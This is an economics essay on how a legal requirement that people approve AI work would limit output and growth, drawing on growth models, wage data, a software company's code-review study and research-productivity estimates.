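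The ceilings fall further if people can't easily change jobs. The calculation assumes that a dollar of wages buys the same amount of approving from anyone. A laid-off lorry driver can learn to approve delivery schedules, but approving a cancer treatment requires an oncologist. If retraining only tripled the amount of approving, the ceiling at a 5 percent share and σ of 0.3 would be about 11 instead of 48.

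Even the lower ceilings allow fast growth until the economy reaches them. Spread over 20 years, the 3.6-fold rise is 6.6 percent a year, more than three times the American average. A 13-fold rise is 14 percent a year, and a 48-fold rise is 21 percent. Growth averaging 30 percent a year for 20 years would raise output 190-fold. At a 5 percent share, that happens only if nearly everyone becomes an approver and σ is close to 0.5.

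These are rises in the level of output, even when they take decades. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited cognitive work could add about 5 percentage points a year to growth if the change took ten years. They describe this as only a "one-time level effect".

### How much approval costs today

No statistical agency reports how much of an economy's spending goes to approval, but wage data give a rough idea. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey for May 2023, managers were about 7 percent of employees and earned a little over twice the average wage, so they received roughly 14 percent of all wages. Compliance officers, who check that firms follow the rules, received about 0.3 percent more. Labour earns about two-thirds of income, so managerial and compliance work makes up nearly 10 percent of costs.

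Much of managers' pay is for work other than approval, such as hiring, motivating, planning and negotiating. If between a quarter and a half of it is for directing and approving work, the share falls to between 2.5 and 5 percent. But the survey leaves out bonuses and self-employed owners, who approve a great deal. Many employees who aren't managers also approve things, such as pharmacists who check prescriptions, auditors who sign accounts and editors who pass articles for publication.

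Ordinary jobs also include decisions that nobody now counts as approvals. A programmer writing a billing system makes hundreds of small decisions while typing, such as what happens when a customer enters the wrong date. If AI writes the code, a person has to approve some of those choices. Jones makes a similar point about research, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The approval rule would turn part of that judgement into oversight labour, so oversight's share of costs could be well above the share that managers now receive for approving.

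A reasonable guess for h, approval's share, is 2 to 10 percent under the looser form of the rule. If σ is 0.3 and the amount of approving stays the same, the ceiling is between 2.7 and 5.3 times today's output. Action approval would probably start from a higher share, because it would cover each action separately. The uncertainty about h matters less than whether other workers can become approvers. At a 5 percent share, letting them do so raises the ceiling from 3.6 to 48 times today's output.

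### Growth after the rise

Once AI has done all it can for the other tasks, output grows only as fast as approval does. Jones and Tonetti study the case in which machines never take over some tasks, and they give examples such as running a kindergarten classroom and comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night. Effective capital on every other task becomes practically infinite, and output settles down to

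Y = A·L,

where L is the number of people and A is their productivity at the tasks that remain. Output per person then grows at the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this at 0.5 percent a year, a value they chose "via introspection" to fit the low baseline in their historical accounts. Their model also has the population growing 1 percent a year, so total output grows about 1.5 percent.

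Growth of 0.5 percent a year is slower than today's, but it would start from a much higher level of output. If unlimited AI had just raised output per person to 3.6 times what it would otherwise have been, an economy without AI growing at 2 percent a year would need 87 years to catch up. After a 48-fold rise, it would need more than 260 years. Several generations would be richer under the approval rule than they would have been without AI, although their incomes would rise by only about 13 percent over 25 years.

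Capital's share of income would fall towards zero, because machines would be so plentiful that another one would add almost nothing. Nearly all income would go to the people who approve decisions. In Restrepo's AGI economy, by contrast, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. An approval rule would therefore shift an enormous amount of income from those owners to approvers, and anyone barred from approving, such as people without a licence, would miss out on most of it.

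Jones and Tonetti find that this long-run slowdown may not be visible for a long time. When they base the speed of automation on the past record of private business, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks always require people.

### Evidence that the elasticity is below one

All these ceilings disappear if the elasticity of substitution is one. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works through that case. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. Bara supposes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks, and that cognitive and physical work combine with an elasticity of one. Output is then

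Y = A·C^(1−β)·P^β,

where C is cognitive work, P is physical work and β is the share of income that goes to physical work. People keep that share of income permanently, but they don't stop growth. If approval took the place of physical work with a 5 percent share, and computing power grew 20 percent a year, output would grow about 19 percent a year forever.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review by Gechert and colleagues that puts the average at 0.3, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower still. When wages rise, firms substitute machines for people partly by handing whole tasks to machines, and the published estimates include that effect while σ doesn't. The argument is even stronger for approval, because the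 law would prevent firms from handing it to machines at all.

The share of private business income that goes to information technology is separate evidence that computing does not easily replace other inputs. If it did, that share would have grown as computing became cheaper. The share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to about 3 percent, even though computers were taking over more tasks, which by itself should have raised it.

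Young (2025) finds that the productivity of capital, as usually measured, has fallen by about 1 percent a year across American private business since 1950, even though machines have improved. Jones and Tonetti confirm this with different data. When σ is below one, automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks and leaves less for each, which lowers measured productivity. The decline is therefore what one would expect if firms had been automating tasks that are poor substitutes for one another.

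These findings make an elasticity below one likely across the economy, but they give little indication of how far below. Jones and Tonetti used a baseline of 0.5 in their January slides and 0.3 in their March paper. Jones's summer article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* seems to use a still lower value. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, or half of all inputs, would raise output by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives for σ of 0.2. With approval at 5 percent of costs and no extra approving, the three values cap output at 20, 3.6 and 2.1 times its starting level. The choice of σ therefore changes the ceiling for a tool AI economy almost tenfold, though it barely affects forecasts for unlimited software.

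No one has measured the elasticity that matters most here, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's work and people's approval of it. It depends partly on the law. If people must approve each action, σ is zero, whatever the wage data suggest. If a person approves a year's budget instead, the AI can improve the work under that budget in many ways, and σ may be well above 0.3.

### Ways round the weak link

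Critics of Jones and Tonetti doubt that any weak link will last, because firms overcame past ones by inventing machines for them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor". The blogger expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Energy and similar limits would then be the weak links. If that forecast is right, full automation would bring explosive growth sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. But the ceiling under an approval rule would stay the same, because the law would keep human labour as the weak link.

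Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task at once, whereas in reality research would concentrate on the bottleneck because improving it would bring the largest rewards. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, and treating progress in AI separately from other ideas so that AI could speed up its own improvement.

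Under an approval rule, digital workers and self-improving AI would bring the economy to its output ceiling sooner without raising it, because the supply of work for every task except approval is already infinite in the formula. Research on approval itself could raise the ceiling by increasing the amount of work that one person can approve.

New goods might also raise output. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, because a new essential task would give the economy one more weak link. They treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a satellite-guided tractor. They also tried a version in which people value variety and new goods bring new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions.

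New products would need approval too, so inventing them wouldn't give people more time to approve things. But they could raise the ceiling on output by shifting spending towards products that need fewer approvals per dollar. For example, one approval might cover $100 of home repairs or $10,000 of video games, so the ceiling would rise if households were happy to spend less on repairs and more on games. This requires people to move their spending towards whatever has become cheap. Historically, spending has shifted towards what has become relatively expensive, a pattern known as the Baumol effect.

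Better tools for approvers are therefore the most promising way around the limit. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines replace people at a task without making people better at it, which may be truer of inverting matrices by hand than of approval. Coey points out that people often use AI alongside their own work on a task. An approver with a good AI assistant might see the three risky clauses in a contract and skip the other ninety. If such tools halved the time needed for a sound approval once every ten years, output per approver would grow about 7 percent a year, far above the 0.5 percent in the model. After 50 years, a decision that now takes an hour would take less than two minutes.

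## What happens when every piece of AI work needs human checking time?

If people must approve every piece of AI work, the amount the economy can use depends on how long each check takes, how many people can do the checking, and whether machines can do part of it.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model how the limits of human checking affect the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, growth comes to depend on people's capacity to confirm that the work is right and to take responsibility for it.

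### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In the simpler version of their model, they rank tasks by difficulty, i, from 0 to 1. Having AI do a task costs

c_A = i/R,

where R is computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI can draw on. As R grows, the cost falls for every task, and firms hand a task to AI once c_A drops below the wage w. Checking the result costs

c_H = w·F/S,

where F is the delay before anyone can tell whether the result was right and S is the checker's accumulated experience. The delay is a few milliseconds when faulty code fails to run and several years when a fund invests in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out. Firms check a task only if c_H is below B, the most they are willing to spend on checking it.

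For example, suppose w is $100 an hour, S is 1 and B is $500. Firms can then afford to check any task whose outcome becomes clear within five hours. Checkers with twice the experience would raise the limit to ten hours, but only if they earned the same wage. Catalini and colleagues think experts' pay may rise faster than their experience, in which case hiring better checkers would make checking more expensive.

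The verifiable share, s, is the fraction of tasks that AI can do at low cost and people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI on many other tasks without checking the results, because others would bear most of the hidden losses. An approval rule would forbid this, so people would have to do those tasks themselves or leave them undone. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini doubts such limits would survive competition between firms.

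The delay F is a poor measure of the human time a check takes. Someone who approves a 30-year loan doesn't spend 30 years checking it. Catalini and colleagues explain that a firm pays an expert in such cases mainly for taking responsibility if the decision goes wrong. Insurers and shareholders can also take that responsibility, and the economy can accumulate the money they need to do so. But it can't accumulate hours of attention, so the time people spend checking is what limits output under an approval rule.

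### Whether checking caps output

Catalini and colleagues claim that economic value is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Their equations for output and effective labour are

Y = A·K^φ·E^(1−φ)

E = (S·T)^(1−α)·(M + s·L)^α.

Here A is technology, K is capital, φ is capital's share of income and E is effective labour. T is the time people spend directing and checking, which counts for more when they have more experience. M is the time they spend on tasks that AI can also do. L is the amount of AI labour, of which only the verifiable share counts.

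These equations put no cap on output. Like Bara's model, they combine human work with everything else at an elasticity of substitution of one, which Catalini and colleagues chose to keep the model simple. Suppose φ is one-third and α is 0.95, which means directing and checking make up 5 percent of effective labour. If AI already does nearly all the other work, then even with no increase in checking time, ten times as much AI labour raises output 4.3-fold and a thousand times as much raises it 79-fold.

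Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI labour grows in step with capital. If the verifiable share stays constant, output then eventually grows at g/[(1−φ)(1−α)] a year, where g is the rate at which technology improves. With the same values and technology improving 1 percent a year, output would eventually grow 30 percent a year. Growth would become explosive even with people doing all the checking, though the economy would take more than a century to get close to that rate.

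The cap would return if the elasticity were below one, which the wage data that Jones and Tonetti rely on make likely, or if the verifiable share fell. Catalini and colleagues write that AI work will outgrow human oversight until the verifiable share falls to zero, but their equations leave this out, because s measures which kinds of task people can afford to check, not how many pieces of work they have time to check. Once firms can afford to check one insurance claim, a billion claims count as checked in the equation.

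The missing condition is that people can check at most H/t pieces of work, where H is the total hours they spend checking and t is the time each check takes. With that condition, effective labour has a ceiling, however cheap AI becomes.

### The arithmetic of checking time

A person who works 1,800 hours a year and spends 10 minutes on each decision can approve 10,800 decisions a year. Their output depends on the value of each decision. It is $108,000 a year if each decision is worth $10, and $10.8 million if each is worth $1,000.

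The average American worker produces roughly $185,000 of output a year. If every worker became an approver, decisions worth about $17 each would match today's output. If output then grew 30 percent a year for 20 years and checking time stayed the same, the average decision would have to be worth more than $3,200.

When AI work is abundant, output is Y = v·H/t, where v is the value per decision. It follows that

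growth in output = growth in value per decision + growth in checking hours − growth in time per check.

If value per decision grows 4 percent a year, hours spent checking grow 0.5 percent and the time per check grows 1 percent, output grows about 3.5 percent a year. Adding the first two rates and subtracting the third is exact for continuously compounded rates and close for small yearly ones.

Checking hours can't grow much faster than the population once everyone who can approve AI work is doing so. Time per check can fall for longer, but not indefinitely. If 30 percent annual growth came only from faster checking, a ten-minute check would have to shrink to about one second within 24 years. Lasting growth therefore has to come mostly from increases in the value of each decision.

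Firms can raise that value by making better products or by asking people to approve larger units of work. Larger units help only if their value grows faster than the time needed to check them. The table shows what happens when each decision covers 100 times as much work.

| How checking time grows | Time per decision | Decisions a year | Output per approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 minutes | 10,800 | 100 times as much |
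| With the square root of the value | 100 minutes | 1,080 | 10 times as much |
| In proportion to the value | 17 hours | 108 | Unchanged |

Repetitive work can come close to the top row. Before releasing a batch of payments, an approver can check 300 of them at random. If all 300 are correct, the approver can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the batch is wrong, whether it contains 10,000 payments or 10 million. But in the larger batch, that could still leave nearly 100,000 wrong payments. The sample would also miss a single large fraud among 10,000 payments 97 percent of the time.

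The bottom row describes work in which every part is different. Approving 100 unrelated contracts with one signature saves no time if the approver still has to read them all.

In the square-root case, larger units could keep output growing 30 percent a year for decades. After 20 years, each approver would make 57 decisions a year, each worth about $620,000 and taking 32 hours. After 40 years, a single decision would take one person more than three years, so a team would have to share the work, and whoever signed would rely on other people's checks.

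### A company that ran short of reviewers

Software companies already face a version of this problem, because AI has made code much faster to write. Programmers submit proposed changes, called pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double the number of changes they completed within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

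Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use raised output about 1.5-fold, so other changes at the company may explain the rest. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and grew with further use.

Reviewing didn't keep up with the company's total number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People left a written comment on 39 percent of changes before the surge and on 21 percent by the end.

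These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval rule would have slowed the company's output. The number of changes with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, little more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had kept commenting on 39 percent of its changes and reviewers had worked no faster, its output of code would have risen about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Changes that got a written comment also took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review.

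The study found no sudden fall in quality. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain later.

The results may not carry over to other companies, because this one put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most. Developers chose when to start using AI, and two alternative statistical methods gave gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The review figures are company-wide trends with no comparison group. Written comments are also only a rough sign of careful checking, since a reviewer may read closely and have nothing to add. But thin review also occurs elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found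 that most pull requests people had written with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.

### Where new checkers come from

The growth formula treats every hour of checking as equally good, but a novice takes longer than an expert and misses more. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI will make experts scarcer, because people become experts by doing the routine work that firms now give to AI. They call this the "missing junior loop". In their simpler model, experience changes each year by

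M + P − d·S,

where M is again the time people spend on tasks that AI can also do, P is the time they spend on simulated practice and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Experience therefore settles at (M + P)/d.

Suppose M falls from 60 percent of people's time to 10 percent and nobody practises to make up for it. Experience eventually falls to a sixth of its old level. If d is 5 percent a year, half of that fall happens within 14 years, and by then a check costs 1.7 times as much at the same wage. If checks took 1.7 times as long, the loss of experience would lower growth by nearly 4 percentage points a year over those 14 years.

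An approval rule would make the problem worse because it would require more checkers while leaving people less of the work that trains them.

The evidence so far concerns hiring. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment held steady or grew where it mostly assisted them. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated the gap at 19 percent. Any resulting shortage of experienced checkers would take years to develop, and some of these young workers may gain experience elsewhere.

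The model probably exaggerates the danger, because in its equation people learn nothing from checking. Editors and judges learn from their decisions, as long as they find out how they turned out. Simulated practice could also replace some of the lost training. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, suggests that AI could train experts faster than ever before.

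Catalini and colleagues add that simulated practice can bring people up to the limits of present knowledge but no further, because AI can take over any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. That objection matters less under an approval rule, because the law would still require a person to approve work that AI could do alone, and simulated practice would remain useful for those tasks.

### Output that checks itself

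Computers can check some kinds of work. A programmer can write a test once, and a computer can run it on every later version of the code. A mathematician can have AI write a proof in a formal language, and a small program can then confirm every step. The mathematician only has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove, which takes no longer for a million-line proof than for a hundred-line one. So the value of each decision can grow without people spending more time on each check.

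Catalini and colleagues accept this. They count checks that a machine can run as ordinary work for AI, and they give mathematical proofs and protein structures as cases where people can safely use an answer without knowing how AI found it. MIT Sloan's press release describes human checking time as "fixed by biology", which goes further than the model. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini said that better tools and rules on liability could turn checking into a "finite, economic, and technological" problem.

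If tests did 80 percent of a ten-minute check, the approver would need two minutes per decision and could approve 54,000 a year. If tests did 99 percent, the approver could approve more than a million. Each step brings a one-time gain, so growth continues only while machines keep taking over part of the remaining checking.

The checking left for people is mostly deciding whether the tests cover the right things. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that AI agents often lower the cost of producing work more than the cost of defending it, especially where judging the work takes expertise. It also predicts that the gap will narrow wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it.

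Economists disagree about whether firms would invest enough in tools for checking AI work. Catalini and colleagues expect them to spend too little, because each firm pays the full cost of learning how to check AI while every other firm shares the benefit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which firms don't necessarily buy too little checking, though society would still gain if they moved some of their spending from AI capacity to checking. An approval rule would give firms a much stronger reason to invest, because a company that could sell only approved work would double its possible sales by halving approval time.

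### When AI checks AI

Most work has no test as decisive as a formal proof, so firms increasingly use one AI system to judge another's work. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system that checks what AI agents have done on a computer. Each check takes tens of calls to AI models and software tools, about ten times as many as asking a model for a single verdict. When the system works from a recording with no evidence about a requirement, it gives no verdict on that requirement. More computing power can handle the extra calls, but a person would have to settle the cases without a verdict.

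Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. If an AI makes a mistake in 1 percent of its work, a checker that misses a tenth of those mistakes lets through 1 faulty piece of work in every 1,000. A second checker that is equally accurate and independent of the first reduces that to 1 in 10,000. But a checker trained on much the same data might miss 80 percent of the mistakes, because it would accept the same wrong answers. It would let through 8 faulty pieces in every 1,000, and a second checker with identical blind spots would catch none of them.

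AI checkers can share blind spots with the systems they check. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a penalty that makes AI systems drift away from what people want many times faster when AI does the checking, but they assume the size of the penalty rather than measuring it. Firms could reduce the overlap by using checkers from different developers or by adding tests that don't depend on a model's judgement. People share blind spots too, so the relevant comparison is between an AI checker and a tired human reviewer with twice the usual workload.

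Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied doesn't settle whether AI reviewers miss the same mistakes as AI authors. The company's AI reviewers covered most of the code without any rise in reversals, but a flaw that both AIs missed would not lead to a reversal until somebody noticed it. The time an approver can save depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If AI checkers catch nearly everything, the approver can concentrate on the few cases they flag. If they miss the same mistakes as the AI that did the work, the approver has to check the unflagged cases too, and checking still takes ten minutes.

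## Can a fixed number of human researchers with better tools sustain growth?

An economy short of people to approve decisions can still grow by inventing things, because an hour of approval is worth more when it covers a better engine or a better drug. But people would have to approve research decisions too. AI could read the literature, write code and analyse results, while people chose the questions, approved the plans and decided which findings to accept. Whether this could sustain growth depends mainly on how much harder each new idea is to find than the last.

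### The idea equation

Economists usually approach this question through semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from research but lasts only if research effort keeps growing. Charles Jones, who made the original argument in 1995, reviews the theory in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). Because everyone can use a new idea at once, income per person depends on the total number of ideas, and more researchers make everyone richer. The idea equation is

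new ideas per year = δ·S·A^φ.

A is the stock of ideas, as measured by TFP, and S is research effort. δ is now the productivity of each researcher, and φ is again how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = δ·S / A^(1−φ).

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at the rate n, the top grows at n and the bottom at (1−φ)·g, so long-run growth is

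g = n/(1−φ).

With φ at −2, for example, research effort that grows 3 percent a year sustains 1 percent growth in ideas.

When φ is exactly 1, the stock of ideas drops out of the fraction and a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. Paul Romer's well-known 1990 model makes this assumption. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, growth fades towards zero, because A keeps rising while the top of the fraction stays the same. After t years, the growth rate is

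g₀/(1 + (1−φ)·g₀·t),

where g₀ is the rate at the start. The table shows how this works out for two values of φ that forecasters have used, with growth starting at 1.5 percent a year and both the workforce and its tools staying as they are.

| Years | Growth, φ = −2 | Stock of ideas, φ = −2 | Growth, φ = 0.45 | Stock of ideas, φ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 25 | 0.7% | 1.3 | 1.2% | 1.4 |
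| 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.1% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.8 | 0.8% | 3.0 |

The stock of ideas keeps growing, but each addition takes longer than the last. If it instead grew at a steady 1.5 percent a year, it would increase 4.5-fold in a century.

### What a better tool adds

Suppose a new AI tool makes every researcher 1.5 times as productive. Growth jumps at once from 1.5 to 2.25 percent, but the extra ideas also use up the easier discoveries sooner. In the long run, the stock of ideas is higher than it would have been by the factor

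1.5^(1/(1−φ)).

That is a rise of about 14 percent if φ is −2 and about 109 percent if φ is 0.45. The rise is the same whether the number of researchers is fixed or growing. In both cases the tool has only a level effect and does not change the long-run growth rate. With a fixed number of researchers, growth falls back to 1.5 percent after about 7 years if φ is −2 and about 40 years if φ is 0.45, and then keeps falling.

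A more powerful tool gives a larger rise, but the growth it brings also fades. It follows from the equation that t years after any one-time gain, however large, a fixed workforce cannot achieve growth in ideas above

1/((1−φ)·t).

If φ is −2, the limit on growth is 3.3 percent a year after ten years and 1.5 percent after 22. If φ is 0.45, the limit is 18 percent after ten years and takes 121 years to fall to 1.5 percent. Even a tool that made researchers a million times as productive could therefore bring only a few years of very fast growth if φ is −2, though it could bring several decades of it if φ is 0.45.

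### Which value of φ the evidence supports

Jones and Tonetti set φ to −2. Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, uses 0.45 in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which compares an economy of AI tools with one of AI agents. Both cite the same study for their values, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

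Bloom and colleagues compared American TFP growth with research effort. They measured effort by dividing national spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, that number rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth didn't rise and eventually slowed. Research productivity, which is TFP growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year.

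In the idea equation, research productivity falls (1−φ) times as fast as ideas grow. Over the period, research productivity fell 5.1 percent a year and TFP grew roughly 1.7 percent, so (1−φ) is about 3 and φ is about −2. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study, interprets its aggregate data the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate that 1 percent more research eventually raises TFP by 0.32 percent, which also matches, since 1/(1−φ) is about a third.

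If φ had been 0.45, research productivity would have fallen by only about 0.9 percent a year, roughly halving over the period instead of falling to 1/41 of its starting level.

Several adjustments bring φ closer to 0.45, though none gets there. Doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. When Bloom and colleagues count research only to the power of 3/4, they get a φ of about −1.4. A power of 1/2 gives −0.7. But duplication also makes extra researchers less useful, so 1 percent more of them would still raise the stock of ideas by only about 0.3 percent in the long run.

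The average researcher may also have become less able as the profession grew. Sytsma cites Ekerdt and Wu's finding that average ability has fallen by about 48 percent, and suggests that such selection explains about half of the measured decline in research productivity. If selection explained half of the yearly rate of decline, φ would be about −0.5. That is probably too high, because Bloom and colleagues measure research by its cost, and less able researchers usually earn less.

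The study's data do support a positive φ for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew 35 percent a year for decades, while research productivity in the industry fell 6.8 percent a year. The ratio of these rates puts 1−φ at about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. This is compatible with the aggregate estimate of −2, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip is much easier than doubling the output of an economy. A forecast for the whole economy should use the aggregate estimate, so −2 is the better value to take from the study, and 0.45 is an optimistic assumption.

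Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell within individual products and firms. This is evidence against the view of some economists that research on each product was as productive as ever and the aggregate figures only reflected a growing number of researchers spread over more products. The productivity of research on seed yields fell about 5 percent a year, and research on cancer and heart disease showed a similar decline. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 percent of the companies in a large sample of listed firms. The firm data are less reliable than the case studies, and the case studies may not be typical, but both show a decline.

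Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests instead that good ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, TFP would understate what researchers discover, and the true φ would be higher. But easier discovery would then do less for growth, because the ideas would still have to reach the market.

### Tools that keep improving

A tool that keeps getting better is different from a one-time gain. If AI raises each researcher's productivity by q percent every year, effective research effort grows at n + q, and long-run growth in ideas becomes

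g = (n + q)/(1−φ).

A fixed number of researchers can then sustain growth, as long as q never falls to zero. If capital earns a third of income, output per person eventually grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP, because a more productive economy also builds more capital. To keep output per person growing 2 percent a year, tools would have to make researchers about 4 percent more productive every year if φ is −2, doubling their productivity every 17 or 18 years. If φ is 0.45, 0.7 percent a year would be enough.

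Explosive growth, with output rising 30 percent a year, would require far larger gains in each researcher's productivity. Those gains would have to be 69 percent a year if φ is −2, which compounds to about 190-fold in a decade, or 10 percent a year if φ is 0.45.

In the past, researchers improved mainly through education, and that cannot continue indefinitely. Charles Jones gives the example of researchers who always get 20 years of schooling, and each year makes them 5 percent more productive. They are more productive than unschooled researchers, but their productivity doesn't keep growing. Schooling could raise productivity without limit only if people learned more per hour in proportion to what their parents knew, and there is essentially no evidence that they do. By his estimate, population growth accounts for about a fifth of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling,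 better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, all of which must eventually level off.

Machines have no such limit on how good they can get, but improving them also takes research. Doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. With (1−φ) at 0.2 and a fixed number of chip researchers, the growth rate of chip density would have halved within about 14 years. If the same limited group of people must both use the tools and improve them, q declines too. AI could keep q up by improving AI, but that brings back the loop between AI and AI research.

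### When human direction is an essential task

The formula with q assumes that tools multiply all of a researcher's work. In practice, tools speed up some tasks and leave others unchanged. Benjamin Jones works out the consequences in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025).

In his model, a research project consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. Machines already do some of the tasks and account for about a third of research budgets. He calculates how much faster research would go, for the same money, if AI became infinitely good at the tasks it does. With an elasticity of 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast if AI did only the tasks machines do today, 4 times as fast if it also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90 percent of them.

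He holds the budget fixed, so laboratories can use the third they used to spend on machines to hire 50% more people. If the number of researchers is fixed, they can't do this, and each figure falls by a third. The table also shows the long-run effect on the stock of ideas, which comes from putting these gains into the idea equation.

| What AI does infinitely well | Speed of research, fixed budget | Speed of research, fixed number of people | Stock of ideas in the long run, φ = −2 | Stock of ideas in the long run, φ = 0.45 |
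|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's machine tasks | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 1.14 times | 2.1 times |
| Also 25% of human tasks | 4 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| Also 90% of human tasks | 225 times | 150 times | 5.3 times | 9,000 times |

The top row gives the same gain as the tool that makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, which is the most a fixed workforce could gain in this model from perfecting the machines it already uses. In the bottom row, a 150-fold speed-up raises ideas about fivefold for one value of φ and by a factor of thousands for the other.

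Even the top row may be too optimistic, because laboratories spend much of their machine budget on microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which better AI would not replace. Benjamin Jones finds that if AI did only half of the machine tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast for the same money, rather than 2.25 times.

The elasticity of 0.5 comes from his research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found an elasticity below one in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so it may not apply to people working with machines. He also gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not sped up drug design as a whole by very much.

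Better tools could sustain growth if the share of tasks left to people kept shrinking. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving that share quadruples the speed of research once AI does the other tasks practically for free. If the share halved every ten years, effective research effort would grow about 14 percent a year, and ideas would grow 4.6 percent a year with φ at −2 or 25 percent with φ at 0.45. An approval rule would eventually stop the share from shrinking, because people would always have to choose questions, approve plans and accept results. If those tasks made up 5 percent of what researchers do now, the share would reach that floor after about 43 years. The first table would then apply again, with growth fading from whatever rate it had reached.

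Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines take over research tasks as well as production. If automation continues as it has in the American private sector, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only because machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

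Not every model of research has this ceiling. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, and multiplies the productivity of the four stages together. He warns that a bottleneck at any stage holds back the whole pipeline. But when stages multiply, the elasticity between them is one, so a tenfold gain in testing speeds up research tenfold even if people choose questions no faster than before. If the other stages kept improving without limit, research could accelerate forever under human direction. Evidence from research teams and experience with tools like AlphaFold favour an elasticity below one.

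Modest gains would still matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising American TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years, the equivalent of three industrial revolutions. But a one-time gain from AI could not produce this lasting rise in the growth rate. If φ is −2, research at the end of the period would have to be about 50 times as productive as it would be without AI. With a fixed workforce and an elasticity of 0.5, that would require AI to take over more than 80 percent of what researchers do now.

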